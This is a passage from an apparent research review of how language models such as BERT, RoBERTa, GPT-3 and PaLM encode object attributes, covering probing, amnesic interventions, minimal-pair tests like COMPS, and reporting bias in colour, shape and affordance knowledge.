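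The probe would answer correctly with eleven yellow objects. It would also do so if the clue were 2 instead of 1, because a smaller weight, which incurs a smaller penalty, would then have the same effect. This change raises the probability to 0.60. BERT's vectors contain many numbers that may each carry part of a clue, so the penalty probably does less harm there. But some low scores for rare attributes may still come from the penalty rather than the vectors.

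The penalty also complicates the evidence that a linear probe cannot detect some attributes. On the original CSLB labels, Sommerauer and Fokkens's neural network did much better than logistic regression on "has pips or seeds" (0.46 against 0.08) and "made of glass" (0.28 against 0). The network may have found combinations of numbers that a linear probe misses, or the penalty may have held logistic regression back. Sommerauer and Fokkens ran logistic regression with scikit-learn's default settings, which include the same penalty of 1.0, while the library's neural networks normally have a much weaker one. Their results cannot distinguish between these explanations. Oneata and colleagues used no penalty, but had too few positive examples to train neural networks.

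Missing labels also lower scores. Oneata and colleagues had GPT-4o judge 278 McRae attributes for 1,854 objects, more than three times as many objects as in the original norms. The number of objects labeled dangerous rose from 121 to 299, which the extra objects could explain. The number labeled as tasting good rose from 28 to 335, which is clearly more than the extra objects would explain and suggests that participants in the original norms often left this attribute out.

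Changing how vectors are read from a model can affect a score more than changing the model. In the same study, DeBERTa v3 outperformed GloVe because its vectors were averaged over layers 0 to 6. With its last layer alone, it scored 31.4 points above chance, well below GloVe's 39.1. The smaller BERT scored only 33.8 even with the better method, so BERT does not always outperform static vectors when the attribute is absent from the input.

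### Readable and used

Even a sound probe score shows only that information is available in a vector. It does not show that BERT uses the information, because the probe is a separate model that the researcher adds. To test whether BERT uses it, researchers change the vector and observe how BERT's output changes.

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, did this by erasing information from the smaller BERT's last layer. They trained a linear classifier to read, say, parts of speech, and removed the directions that it relied on. For a direction **u** of length 1, the new vector is

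**h**′ = **h** − (**h**·**u**)**u**

They then trained another classifier on what was left, removed its directions too, and repeated this until no classifier could do better than always guessing the most common label. BERT's output layer then predicted each word from the altered vector. Because any alteration can harm the predictions, they also removed the same number of random directions for comparison. Finally, they gave the correct labels back to the model, which should restore its performance if nothing else important was lost.

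| Information removed | Probe accuracy before removal (%) | Directions removed | Word prediction after removal (%) | After removing random directions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |

Before any information was removed, BERT predicted about 94% of the words correctly, a high figure because the words were visible in the input. Removing part-of-speech information hurt word prediction far more than removing random directions did. Probes could also easily recover phrase boundaries, which guessing would get right only 59% of the time, but removing that information did not affect word prediction. BERT may use phrase boundaries in earlier layers, but its final step does not depend on them. Across six kinds of information, probe accuracy had almost no correlation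 with how much removal hurt word prediction, though six is a very small sample.

The method removed too much information to support some of these conclusions. Taking 738 directions out of a vector of 768 numbers leaves very little of it. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated the experiment in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* and found that random removal did more damage than removing grammatical relations. They then tried mean projection, which removes one direction per class. That direction is the difference between the average vector of the class and the average of the rest. Removing parts of speech now took 12 directions and lowered word prediction accuracy from 94.1% to 86.9%, while removing 12 random directions had almost no effect. With LEACE, which is mathematically guaranteed to leave no linear information about the classes,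 accuracy was 90.2%. So BERT does use parts of speech, but less than the original experiment suggested.

Studies from 2026 also found that information can be readable from a model's vectors but have little effect on its predictions, this time in newer models and for information closer to object attributes. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) tested whether a concept's broader category can be read from its vector, and whether changing that information in the vector changes the model's word predictions. The category was readable in all four models, but in Qwen3 14B the changes had only a weak effect on the predictions. *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* (2026) intervened on relations such as synonymy and antonymy and found strong effects in Llama 3.1 but minimal ones in GPT-2. *Characterizing the Role of Similarity in the Property Inferences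 of Language Models* (2024) applied causal tests to the way models extend a category's attributes to its members.

*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) examined a probe that classified statements as true or false. The study broke Gemma 2's vectors into simpler components and ranked them by their importance to the probe and, separately, by their influence on the model's answers. The two rankings overlapped by only about 12%. Switching off components that mattered to both the probe and the answers changed up to 27% of the answers, compared with 6% for components that mattered only to the probe.

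A model can also use information that a probe reads poorly. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined image models that count objects. In the middle layers, the vectors at the objects' positions influenced the final count, although a probe could barely read the count from them. In the last layer, a probe could easily read the count from those vectors, but they no longer influenced the final count.

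Da and Kasai's [CLS] vectors are poorly suited to testing whether BERT uses an attribute. They probably come from the last layer. If so, the pretrained model uses them only to judge whether two sentences are adjacent, and erasing yellowness from them could not change any predicted word. A researcher would have to alter the vector at *lemon* in an earlier layer and see whether "yellow" becomes less likely in "The colour of a lemon is ___."

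The alteration would also need to leave BERT's other knowledge about lemons unchanged. Many yellow objects are fruits, so the difference between the average yellow object and the average of the rest probably contains some information about being a fruit. *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* (2025) measured such side effects by shifting a word's input vector along one direction of meaning and then checking the model's associations on a different one, such as kind versus cruel. A similar test for the lemon would check whether BERT still completes "A lemon is a kind of ___" with "fruit".

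## Tests by word prediction and sentence comparison

Researchers can also test what a language model has learned about objects without training a probe. They write a text in which the right answer should be more probable than the wrong ones, then compare the probabilities the model assigns to each answer. This method has no classifier that could memorise the labels, and a correct answer depends on information that the model uses in its own predictions. However, the probabilities also depend on the wording of the text and on how common each word is.

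### Naming an object from its attributes

Weir, Poliak and Van Durme (2020), in *Probing Neural Language Models for Human Tacit Assumptions*, tested whether BERT and RoBERTa could predict an object's name from a list of its attributes. For example, many animals fit "A ___ has fur", and fewer fit "A ___ has fur, is big, and has claws". Once the sentence also mentions being brown and living in woods, the best answer is a bear. The attributes came from the CSLB norms. The first prompt for each object used the attribute that most participants had named, and each later prompt added one more, up to ten. With 266 objects, this made 2,660 prompts. Weir and colleagues left out objects whose names begin with a vowel sound, because the "A" before the blank would have made the models less likely to predict them.

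For each prompt, the model ranks about 21,000 words by probability. The score is the reciprocal of the right word's rank: 1 for first place, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third. The mean reciprocal rank (MRR) averages this over all *n* prompts:

MRR = (1/*n*) Σ<sub>*i*</sub> 1/rank<sub>*i*</sub>

With ten attributes, BERT Large ranked *bus* second (behind *car*), *taxi* fifth and *helicopter* first. Its MRR on these three objects is (1/2 + 1/5 + 1)/3, or 0.57. RoBERTa Large ranked *bus* and *taxi* first and *helicopter* second (behind *plane*), so its MRR is 0.83.

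Across all the objects, RoBERTa Large scored 0.23 with one attribute. With ten, the four models scored between about 0.5 and 0.85, and RoBERTa Large scored highest. Most of the improvement came from the first four or five attributes. RoBERTa Large did better with four attributes than any other model did with ten. RoBERTa has the same design as BERT but was trained on much more text.

Weir and colleagues mistakenly write that an MRR above 0.5 means that the model's first answer is right in most cases. A model that ranked the right word second on every prompt would score 0.5 without ever getting the first answer right. If *p* is the share of prompts on which the right word comes first, every other prompt has a reciprocal rank of at most 1/2, so the MRR is at most *p* + (1 − *p*)/2, and *p* is at least 2 × MRR − 1. An MRR of 0.85 therefore guarantees that the first answer was right at least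 70% of the time.

However, some of the answers counted as wrong are reasonable. RoBERTa Large's first answer was *phone* for the telephone and *cow* for the buffalo, whose ten attributes are all consistent with a cow.

Weir and colleagues also made prompts from one attribute category at a time. They used only visual, functional and encyclopedic attributes, because few objects have more than two or three attributes in the other categories. RoBERTa Large did about equally well with functional and encyclopedic attributes, and less well with visual ones. Weir and colleagues point out that the average perceptual attribute in CSLB applies to about six objects, and the average non-perceptual one to about three. An attribute that fits more objects is a poorer clue to any one of them, so the lower visual score may not reflect weaker visual knowledge.

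Suppose a model can identify exactly which objects have an attribute but can only rank those objects at random. Its expected reciprocal rank is (1 + 1/2 + 1/3)/3, or 0.61, if there are three such objects, and 0.41 if there are six. With a single clue, a model that identifies the objects perfectly for both kinds of attribute could therefore score 20 points lower on the visual ones.

In a probing study, the same difference favours visual attributes, because probes tend to get higher F1 scores on widely shared attributes. This could explain why visual attributes had the second-highest median in Da and Kasai's results but were the poorest clues for RoBERTa, so the two results may not conflict.

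Attributes that many participants had named also worked better as clues than those that few had named. Weir and colleagues conclude that the models are worse at capturing assumptions that fewer people share. However, an attribute that only two or three out of 30 people think of may also describe the object poorly.

### Listing the attributes of a named object

Weir and colleagues then reversed the test by naming the object and leaving the attribute blank, much as the CSLB team had done with people. They put "Everyone knows that" before each sentence to encourage general statements. The table shows two of the prompts, with the number of participants who gave each answer and the probabilities from RoBERTa Large.

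| Prompt | People's answers | RoBERTa Large's answers |
|---|---|---|
| a bear has ___ | fur 27, claws 15, teeth 11, cubs 7, paws 7 | teeth 0.36, claws 0.18, eyes 0.05, ears 0.03, horns 0.02 |
| a ladder is made of ___ | metal 25, wood 20, plastic 4, aluminum 2, rope 2 | wood 0.33, steel 0.08, metal 0.07, aluminum 0.03, concrete 0.03 |

Some of RoBERTa's answers are plainly wrong, such as horns on a bear. Others, such as eyes and ears, are true of bears but count as wrong because people didn't list them. People leave out what seems too obvious to mention, as they did with breathing in the CSLB norms. They will write that a cow goes "moo" but not that it has a heart. The participants also knew they were meant to describe the object, whereas RoBERTa was only completing a sentence. A mismatch with the norms can therefore mean that the model lacks a fact, or only that it ranks true facts differently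 from people.

The score was mean average precision. Each word that people listed contributes the share of listed words among all the words the model ranked at least as high, and these shares are then averaged. For the bear, *teeth* and *claws* rank first and second, so each contributes 1. If people had listed only the five words in the table, the score would be at least 2/5. RoBERTa Large averaged 0.50 for sentences with "made of", 0.46 for "is a", 0.32 for "has", 0.26 for "has a" and 0.19 for "is". The good result for "is a" fits the high scores of taxonomic attributes in probing studies. The poor result for "is" is harder to interpret because so many kinds of word can follow it; for example, BERT Large's first completion for the hamster was "dead".

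The form of the test caused other errors too. The verb "has" allows completions such as "has arrived", which name no attribute. Completions for "anchor" included "a job" and "a personality", which fit the word's other sense, a television presenter. Both versions of BERT completed "is made of" with "wood" for nearly every object, so a correct answer for the ladder is very weak evidence that they know what ladders are made of. Because the models fill in only one word, the test had to leave out every attribute that takes more than one word to express, such as being found in forests.

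Removing the opening phrase "Everyone knows that" lowered RoBERTa Large's score for "has" by nearly 0.3, to almost zero. Averaged over the models, removing it lowered scores by 0.05 for "is" and 0.1 for "has", but raised them by 0.06 for "is a". A phrase that adds no information about bears can therefore determine whether the test finds evidence that a model encodes their attributes.

Researchers can ask newer models for a list, which avoids the single-word limit. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) did this with three leading models, repeating two studies in which people had listed attributes of abstract nouns. It compared the kinds of attribute that people and models gave, and found that the models describe such concepts differently from people. Such a comparison still depends on which attributes each list includes, even when every answer is true.

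### Comparing two sentences

Minimal pairs avoid the problem of many possible answers. A minimal pair is two sentences that differ in a single element, such as "A horse has hooves" and "A dog has hooves". The model passes if it gives a higher probability to the true one. The attribute can have any number of words, and the model doesn't have to generate it.

Misra and colleagues built COMPS, a set of 49,280 such pairs, from their hand-extended version of the CSLB norms. They keep the attribute the same, change the object, and compare the probability of the attribute given each beginning. For a model to pass on the hooves, the following must hold:

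log *p*("has hooves." | "A horse") > log *p*("has hooves." | "A dog")

GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters that processes text from left to right, scored −3.83 for the horse and −4.96 for the dog, so it passed. The scored words are the same in both sentences, so the fact that *dog* is a more common word than *horse* has no direct effect. For models like BERT, which don't process text from left to right, Misra and colleagues approximate these scores by masking the words of the attribute one at a time.

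They argue that this test is more precise than probing. The norms may list "breathes", "grows" and "is an animal" for the same set of objects. Three probes that take the object's vector as input would then have identical labels and get identical scores, even if the model encoded only one of the facts. A minimal pair names the attribute, so it tests each fact separately. The objection applies less to Da and Kasai, whose probes also received a sentence that named the attribute.

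COMPS also controls how hard the wrong answers are to rule out. It pairs each object that has an attribute with four that lack it, three of which are similar to the right object. One is the closest to it in WordNet, a database that arranges words in a hierarchy of categories. Another shares the most attributes with it, and a third has the most similar GloVe vector. The fourth is random. For the zebra's stripes, the alternatives were a horse, a deer, a giraffe and a bat.

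This choice made a large difference to the 22 models in the study, which included BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2. Even the weakest model was right 71% of the time against random objects. The best result against similar objects was 76%, and some models were as much as 25 points less accurate than against random ones. It is easy to tell that a lion is a mammal and tea is not, but much harder to choose between a walrus and a shark. GPT-J, the best model overall, was right against all four alternatives in 53% of cases, compared with 6.25% for guessing. Probing studies that treat every unlisted object as a negative example mostly test easy distinctions.

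On this strict measure, the highest accuracy any model reached was 71% for taxonomic attributes, 57% for functional, 50% for visual, 48% for encyclopedic and 43% for other perceptual ones. Taxonomic attributes come first by a clear margin, as in Da and Kasai's results for BERT, where the median taxonomic probe was perfect. The other categories rank differently on the two tests. Functional attributes rise from fourth to second, and other perceptual ones fall from third to last.

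### Passing attributes to a new object

People who know that birds breathe don't need to be told that a particular robin does. Misra and colleagues tested this kind of inference, called property inheritance, with an invented object. They told the model that a wug is a horse and measured the probability it assigned to a wug having hooves. The model can't rely on a memorised phrase such as "horses have hooves", because training text is unlikely to discuss the hooves of wugs.

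The model could still succeed because the words *horse* and *hooves* often occur together. A harder version therefore mentions two invented objects, one of which is a distraction. The table gives the average accuracy of the 22 models on animals, with chance at 50%.

| Test | Example | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Known object | A horse / dog has hooves. | 67.1 |
| New object | A wug is a horse / dog. Therefore, a wug has hooves. | 68.9 |
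| Distraction first | A dax is a dog. A wug is a horse. Therefore, a wug / dax has hooves. | 59.2 |
| Distraction in between | A wug is a horse. A dax is a dog. Therefore, a wug / dax has hooves. | 47.2 |

The models did slightly better on the second test than on the first, although the second looks harder. They also passed it in 41% of the cases where they had failed the direct comparison. Without the information that horses have hooves, a model has no good basis for attributing hooves to a wug, so some of these successes must have come from something other than inheritance.

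In the last two tests, *horse*, *dog* and *hooves* appear in both sentences of the pair, and only the invented word after "Therefore" differs, so the model has to track which new object is the horse, not just associate horses with hooves. A model that always chose the object mentioned last would score 100% with the distraction first and 0% with it in between. Averaging the two rows cancels this bias and gives 53%, so the typical model was barely better than chance at tracking the objects. The bias was strongest in the larger left-to-right models. GPT-J scored 26 points below chance with the distraction in between.

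Misra and colleagues ran two checks on the wording. When they replaced "is a" with "is a type of", the models made the same choice in 90% of cases. When they replaced *wug* and *dax* with randomly generated words, the models made the same choice in 93% of cases without a distraction but only about 73% with one. Some choices in the distraction tests therefore depended on the invented words, though the average results were similar.

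GPT-3 and its early successors were right about 90% of the time without a distraction, but still scored below chance when a distraction came in between. All these models date from 2022 or earlier, and none had seen any examples of the task. They failed at following a short text, which doesn't show that they lacked facts about horses.

### Category membership and similarity

Later models handle simple inheritance better, but they don't rely only on category membership. In *Characterizing the Role of Similarity in the Property Inferences of Language Models*, Rodriguez, Mueller and Misra asked four instruction-tuned models with 2 to 9 billion parameters questions such as whether robins are "daxable", given that birds are. The right answer was yes for members of the category and no for everything else. Half of the non-members resembled the category, as a bee resembles a bird, and half, such as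 a cabinet, did not.

The models answered correctly in 79% to 90% of cases. They were also more likely to answer yes when the object was more similar to the category. The correlation was between 0.59 and 0.68 when similarity was measured from people's judgments of which of three objects is the odd one out. This is partly because members usually resemble their category more than non-members do, but similarity also made a difference among the members alone. In psychological experiments, people likewise extended a new attribute of birds to robins more readily than to penguins, though they agreed that both are birds.

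Rodriguez and colleagues then looked for the part of each network that encoded the judgment "B is a kind of A". They trained a method to find directions in the model's vectors, and copied the values along those directions from one question into another. Copying from a question about birds and robins into one about birds and orchids should change the answer from "no" to "yes". At the best position in each network, this worked in 80% to 85% of mixed cases. With only atypical members and similar non-members, the rate fell to 63–67%, though the fall was just three to five points when they measured similarity with vectors learned from text. The models seem to store category and similarity partly together.

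A probe can take a shortcut by predicting that an object has a beak from its resemblance to birds. The model may also use resemblance to assign attributes to objects, in which case the probe's shortcut reflects how the model works.

Sobotka, Goliakova and colleagues (2026) show in *Latent Taxonomies* how such inferences can arise. They continued training several open models on ordinary text mixed with sentences about eight made-up objects. The sentences never mentioned categories, but objects in the same hidden category shared attributes. Another attribute appeared with only one object. After training, the models gave that attribute a higher probability for the object's closest relative than they gave to comparable attributes of more distant objects. This difference disappeared when the researchers removed the shared attributes from the text.

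Predicting the next word was therefore enough to make an attribute spread within a category. A model could learn that turtles breathe without ever reading it, which would partly make up for reporting bias. But with the same amount of text, the effect was weaker in larger models, up to 7 billion parameters. Sobotka and colleagues suggest that these models memorise the separate facts quickly, so they need the categories less.

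A model can also encode a category without using it well. *Vision-and-Language Training Helps Deploy Taxonomic Knowledge but Does Not Fundamentally Alter It* (Qin, Varghese and colleagues, 2025) compared seven language models with versions trained further on images and text. In one test, the models read a description of a scene, such as a dog on a surfboard, and answered whether it included any mammals. To count as correct, a model also had to answer no for four unsuitable categories, such as fruit. Six of the seven image-trained versions did better than the originals, though the test contained no images.

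When Qin and colleagues asked the models direct questions, such as whether a cat is an animal, the two models in most pairs did about equally well. The relations among their word vectors were also nearly the same, with correlations of 0.95 to 0.99 within each pair. Qin and colleagues conclude that the extra training improved the use of taxonomic knowledge more than the knowledge itself. The training may simply have given the models practice in answering questions about scenes. Without the description, the image-trained versions mostly did little better than chance, so they had not memorised the answers, but this doesn't rule out a benefit from practice. Under either explanation, a model can score low on a question-answering task despite having good knowledge of the categories.

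### When a single comparison misleads

A minimal pair can give the wrong result if a model favours one of the two nouns regardless of the attribute. Bylinina (2026) ran into this problem in *Augustinian BabyLM* when testing visual attributes with pairs such as a green cucumber and a green dune. Unlike COMPS, her test scored the whole sentence, including the noun. She trained small models on about 10 million words and, in some of them, initialised the vectors of certain words from image data instead of random numbers.

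In one training run, starting some nouns with image-based vectors raised accuracy by 5.1 points when the true sentence contained one of those nouns, and lowered it by 4.9 points when the false sentence did. The model favoured those nouns whether or not they were correct. Bylinina therefore scored each pair of nouns together with its mirror image, in which the other noun is the correct one, and this effect nearly vanished. Pairs in which both nouns had image-based vectors still improved by about three points, compared with one point for the other pairs. But those nouns were also more common in the training text, and after Bylinina adjusted for frequency, both groups improved by about one point. The image-trained models were better overall, but the test did not show that the gain came from the words that had received image data.

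Changing the attribute as well as the noun is another remedy. Stepanova, Titov and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Minimal Pair*, studied social stereotypes, where researchers often compare a statement about one group with the same statement about another. One version of Llama 3.1 gave "are good at math" a higher probability after "Girls" than after "Boys", but it did the same for "are bad at math". Between 17% and 30% of the stereotypes that they tested showed this kind of contradiction. Their solution is to subtract one comparison from the other. Writing *x* for the average log probability per token of an attribute and *y* for that of its opposite, the score for groups 1 and 2 is

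(*x*<sub>1</sub> − *x*<sub>2</sub>) − (*y*<sub>1</sub> − *y*<sub>2</sub>)

With boys as group 1, the differences are −0.33 for "good" and −0.48 for "bad", so the score is 0.15. After its general preference for "Girls" cancels out, the model links being good at maths slightly more with boys than with girls. COMPS changes only the noun, so a general preference for one noun can also affect its individual pairs. Its averages are probably less affected, since an object that is the right answer for one attribute can be the wrong answer for another.

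Stepanova and colleagues checked their approach on ordinary objects from the McRae norms. They found 12 pairs of opposite attributes, such as hot and cold, with a median of 17 objects per pair. For each object, they compared two sentences, such as "The oven is hot" and "The oven is cold", and calculated how strongly the model favoured the first. They then measured how well this preference separated the objects that people had called hot from those they had called cold. The nine models, with 8 to 70 billion parameters, generally did well. They did worse on warm and cool, but those labels are doubtful because the objects are largely clothes and bedding.

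This design avoids the problem of missing labels, because it includes an object only if people listed one of the two attributes. However, the results still depend on wording. Stepanova and colleagues split the paraphrases of each English stereotype into two random halves and used each half to rank the stereotypes by strength. The two rankings correlated at only about 0.7. The method also needs attributes with a natural opposite, such as hot and cold. Attributes like having a shell or being a fruit don't have one, so the method cannot replace probes or COMPS across all five categories.

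## Which categories are weak, and why

Da and Kasai attributed BERT's low scores to reporting bias, writers' habit of leaving out what everyone knows. If this is right, writers should mention an object's colour less often when everyone knows it, and models should do worst on the attributes that text mentions least. Text that describes pictures should help, because its writers have to state what they see. Larger models trained on the same kind of text as BERT should have the same gaps. Later research has clearly confirmed the prediction about writers, but the evidence about models is much more mixed.

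### Colour in text and in small models

Colour is a convenient test case because English has only eleven basic colour words. Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues (2021), in *The World of an Octopus*, asked crowd workers how often 521 common objects come in each of the eleven colours. They averaged the answers into a distribution for each object and called the dataset CoDa. A lemon, for example, is 73% yellow. (To catch careless workers, they put spinach in every batch and rejected the batch unless the worker rated it more than half green.)

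They then sorted the objects by number of typical colours and counted how often a colour word comes directly before each object's name.

| Typical colours | Objects | Example | Preceded by a colour word in Google Books (%) | In Wikipedia (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 198 | carrot | 5.6 | 1.5 |
| Two to four | 208 | apple | 9.7 | 1.9 |
| Any | 115 | shirt | 20.3 | 3.0 |

Writers are much less likely to mention a colour when readers can guess it. A typical object in CoDa appears millions of times in Google Books, so even 5.6% of those appearances is a lot of colour words, but they are often misleading. For example, "green banana" appears more than four times as often as "yellow banana". For objects with one typical colour, the colour word that most often precedes the object's name is correct only 44% of the time.

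The language models in the study did no better than these counts. Given prompts such as "Most bananas are ___", the best version of RoBERTa chose the right colour for 43% of the one-colour objects, GPT-2 for 40%, and ALBERT, a compact relative of BERT, for 34%. These scores are generous because Paik and colleagues used whichever prompt worked best for each object.

They also compared each model's full ranking of the eleven colours with the human ranking. RoBERTa's correlation was 0.48 for one-colour objects and 0.53 for objects that come in any colour, and they treat such differences as a sign of reporting bias. But this measure can penalise one-colour objects for another reason. The rank correlation is

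ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

where *d* is the difference between a colour's two ranks and *n* is the number of colours, here 11. Suppose a model correctly puts orange first for the carrot and orders the other ten colours at random. The sum of *d*² then averages 165, so the expected correlation is 1 − 990/1320, or 0.25. The model has given the right answer, but it scores poorly because most of the ranking concerns colours that carrots almost never have. The models' failure to beat simple counts is better evidence that they had absorbed the bias in their training text.

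### Colour in larger models

Liu and colleagues used CoDa to test models up to a thousand times larger. They used the prompt "It is known that most bananas have the color ___", either alone or after five worked examples about other objects. The table shows how often each model chose the right colour for the one-colour objects.

| Model | Parameters | No examples (%) | Five examples (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
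| Counts from Google Books | – | 43.9 | – |
| GPT-3, smallest | about 350 million | 20.2 | 19.7 |
| GPT-3, largest | about 175 billion | 71.2 | 82.3 |
| PaLM | 8 billion | 34.8 | 53.0 |
| PaLM | 62 billion | 44.4 | 73.2 |
| PaLM | 540 billion | 53.0 | 80.8 |

The largest models nearly doubled the accuracy of the counts, and some of their remaining errors are debatable. Liu and colleagues describe ten PaLM errors and consider only one, a red picnic basket, a clear mistake.

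The correlation with text also stopped rising in larger models. Over all of CoDa, with five examples, GPT-3's correlation with human judgments rose from 0.25 in the smallest version to 0.62 in the largest. Its correlation with the book counts rose from 0.42 to 0.57 and then slipped to 0.56. If the models had only memorised which words occur together, their correlation with the book counts should have kept rising as accuracy improved.

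Liu and colleagues offer two possible explanations. Typical colours may appear in longer passages, which counts of two- and three-word phrases miss. Or the models may have learned what "most" implies, since a writer who mentions a blue banana is unlikely to say that most bananas are blue. On either explanation, the text contains the right colour, but small models failed to extract it. The five examples do not give the colour of a carrot, yet they raised the accuracy of the largest PaLM model by 28 points, so the plain prompt had missed much of what the model had learned.

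*Can Vision-Language Models Truly Understand Images?* (November 2026) reported almost the opposite problem. Most of the vision-language models it tested got only around 30% of the colour questions right on its benchmark of images that defy common sense. One likely reason is that they answered with an object's usual colour instead of the colour in the picture, which they could only do if they had learned the usual colour.

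### Relations among colours

Even small models learned something about colour from text. Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021), in *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, tested whether the vectors for colour words reflect how similar the colours look. They compared the similarities between the vectors for 18 common colour words with the similarities between the colours in CIELAB, a space in which distance approximates perceived difference. The rank correlation was 0.26 for BERT's best layer, using vectors from natural sentences, and 0.23 for fastText, a static method. Both correlations are modest but unlikely to be due to chance. In BERT's vectors, as in CIELAB, violet is close to purple and pink and far from olive and black.

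A further experiment, by Abdou and colleagues, is weaker evidence than it looks, because the mixture of names people use for a colour already indicates what the colour is. They gave each of 330 colour samples a vector by averaging the vectors of the words that 51 people had used for it. A linear map from these vectors to CIELAB had a selectivity of up to 0.78. But if 40 people call a sample green and 11 call it blue, it is probably a bluish green, and a linear map could recover that mixture even if the vectors for *green* and *blue* were random. Vectors made from simple word counts reached 0.70 to 0.72. The control shuffled the colours among the samples, which also breaks the link between the names and the colours, so it could not reveal the problem.

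The main evidence is therefore the correlations between similarities, which concern how colours relate to one another rather than what colour objects are. A model may place orange between red and yellow without having learned that carrots are orange. These results are compatible with the poor scores on CoDa, because writers have no reason to hide how colours relate but leave out the colour of carrots.

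### Shape and material

*Visual Commonsense in Pretrained Unimodal and Multimodal Models* (Zhang, Van Durme and colleagues, 2022) extended the test to other visual attributes. Its dataset, ViComTe, takes its answers from Visual Genome, a collection of photographs with human descriptions of the objects. The right answer is the description people used most often, such as "oval" for an egg. A model chooses from 12 colours, 12 shapes or 18 materials.

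The smaller BERT chose the right shape for 6.7% of objects, worse than random guessing (8.3%). Zhang and colleagues attribute this to reporting bias. In Wikipedia, they counted about 331,000 cases of a noun with a colour, 308,000 with a material and 196,000 with a shape. But when they tested the same model in other ways, its score for shape was very different.

| How they questioned BERT | Colour (%) | Shape (%) | Material (%) |
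|---|---|---|---|
| Average over seven written prompts | 11.7 | 6.7 | 30.0 |
| Right if any of the seven prompts succeeds | 41.8 | 64.3 | 55.3 |
| Trained prompt | 47.4 | 76.1 | 45.2 |
| Logistic regression on BERT's vectors | 51.4 | 78.4 | 51.1 |

Accepting a right answer from any of the seven prompts is too lenient, since seven independent random guesses at a shape would succeed 46% of the time. The trained prompt is a fairer test. It replaces the prompt's words with learned vectors and keeps BERT's weights fixed. With this prompt, shape goes from the worst of the three attributes to the best, even though Wikipedia mentions shape least.

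BERT's score of 6.7% on shape reflects the prompts far more than it reflects what BERT knows. Even with the averaged prompts, BERT's ranking of all 12 shapes agreed with Visual Genome better than its rankings of colours or materials did, with a correlation of 0.39 compared with 0.26 and 0.34. Its first choice was usually wrong, perhaps because the prompts favoured certain shape words whatever the object. How much BERT knows about shape is still uncertain, because a trained prompt can also learn which shapes are common, and Zhang and colleagues do not report how well a model would do by always giving the most common one.

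Zhang and colleagues' comparison of one-colour objects with others is also ambiguous. With logistic regression, BERT chose the right colour for 55% of the objects with one dominant colour and 46% of those with no fixed colour. However, the rank correlation was lower for the first group (0.37) than for the second (0.57). They take the correlations as a sign of reporting bias, but the carrot calculation suggests that the measure alone would produce this pattern.

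They also conclude that larger models do no better, which conflicts with the results for GPT-3 and PaLM. Their evidence is weak, because all their models are small by later standards, and with averaged prompts BERT Large beat the smaller BERT on all three attributes, by 22 points on shape. BERT Large scored lower on colour only after prompt training. Its scores after training are identical to those before, so the training may have failed or the table may contain an error.

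### Captions without pictures

The best evidence that reporting bias affects models comes from another part of the same study. Models trained on images usually learn from captions as well, so either the images or the captions could explain better scores on visual attributes. Zhang and colleagues separated the two by training a BERT-style model, CaptionBERT, from scratch on captions and similar text about images, without the images. They compared it with ordinary BERT and with Oscar, a version of BERT trained further on images and text together. The table uses the lenient scoring, which accepts a right answer from any prompt.

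| Model | Training data | Colour (%) | Shape (%) | Material (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | books and Wikipedia | 41.8 | 64.3 | 55.3 |
| CaptionBERT | text about images | 70.0 | 91.4 | 54.6 |
| Oscar | BERT's data, then images and text about them | 59.8 | 89.3 | 74.6 |

For colour and shape, text about images was enough, without the images themselves. Keeping BERT's design but changing the kind of text had a large effect, as reporting bias predicts, because someone describing a photograph of a banana has a reason to write "yellow", whereas a novelist usually doesn't. For material, however, the images seem to have mattered.

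Some of CaptionBERT's advantage may come from overlap with the test, because part of its training text consists of questions about Visual Genome images. CoDa doesn't have this problem, because its answers come from separate crowd workers. On CoDa, CaptionBERT also ranked colours better than BERT, but Oscar ranked them better than both, so the images probably contributed something beyond the captions.

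Captions also leave information out. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (2026) examines whether training data for models that combine images and text lacks certain kinds of information because everyone omits them unless specifically told to include them. As its title suggests, the paper offers little hope that more data of the same sort would fix this. Typical colour may thus be an easy case, since text does sometimes state it. Larger models cannot recover information that text neither states nor implies.

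### From objects to actions

Functional attributes should suffer less from reporting bias, because people write about what they do with things. In *Do Neural Language Representations Learn Physical Commonsense?*, Forbes, Holtzman and Choi tested this using affordances, psychologists' term for the actions an object allows, such as wearing boots or lacing them up.

To fill in missing labels in the McRae norms, they first kept 514 objects and 50 attributes, asked three people about each of the 25,700 pairs, and used only the labels on which at least two agreed. They then collected labels for 1,024 objects in 220 photographs, because a name like "bottle" can refer to objects with different attributes, such as a glass drinks bottle and a plastic shampoo bottle. People also chose the actions that each photographed object brought to mind from a list of 504 verbs. The three most common choices counted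 as right answers, and three other actions served as wrong ones.

Models had to judge whether two things go together: an object and an attribute, an object and an action, or an action and an attribute. The table shows micro F1, which is calculated from all the decisions in a task pooled together. The baseline is the better of random guessing and always giving the most common answer.

| Task | Example | Baseline | GloVe | BERT | Human expert |
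|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object and attribute, from names | accordion, squishy | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.67 |
| Object and attribute, from photographs | bottle, made of glass | 0.22 | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.61 |
| Object and action | boots, lace up | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| Action and attribute | plug in, uses electricity | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.37 | 0.40 |

BERT scored highest, at 0.88, on the connection between objects and actions. Forbes, Holtzman and Choi point out that this is the only connection that text states directly. For example, "She laced up her boots" contains both the object and the action. But most of BERT's score comes from how they built the task, since the baseline already scores 0.82, and BERT was not significantly better than GloVe. BERT's lead over the baseline is much larger on the connection between objects and attributes.

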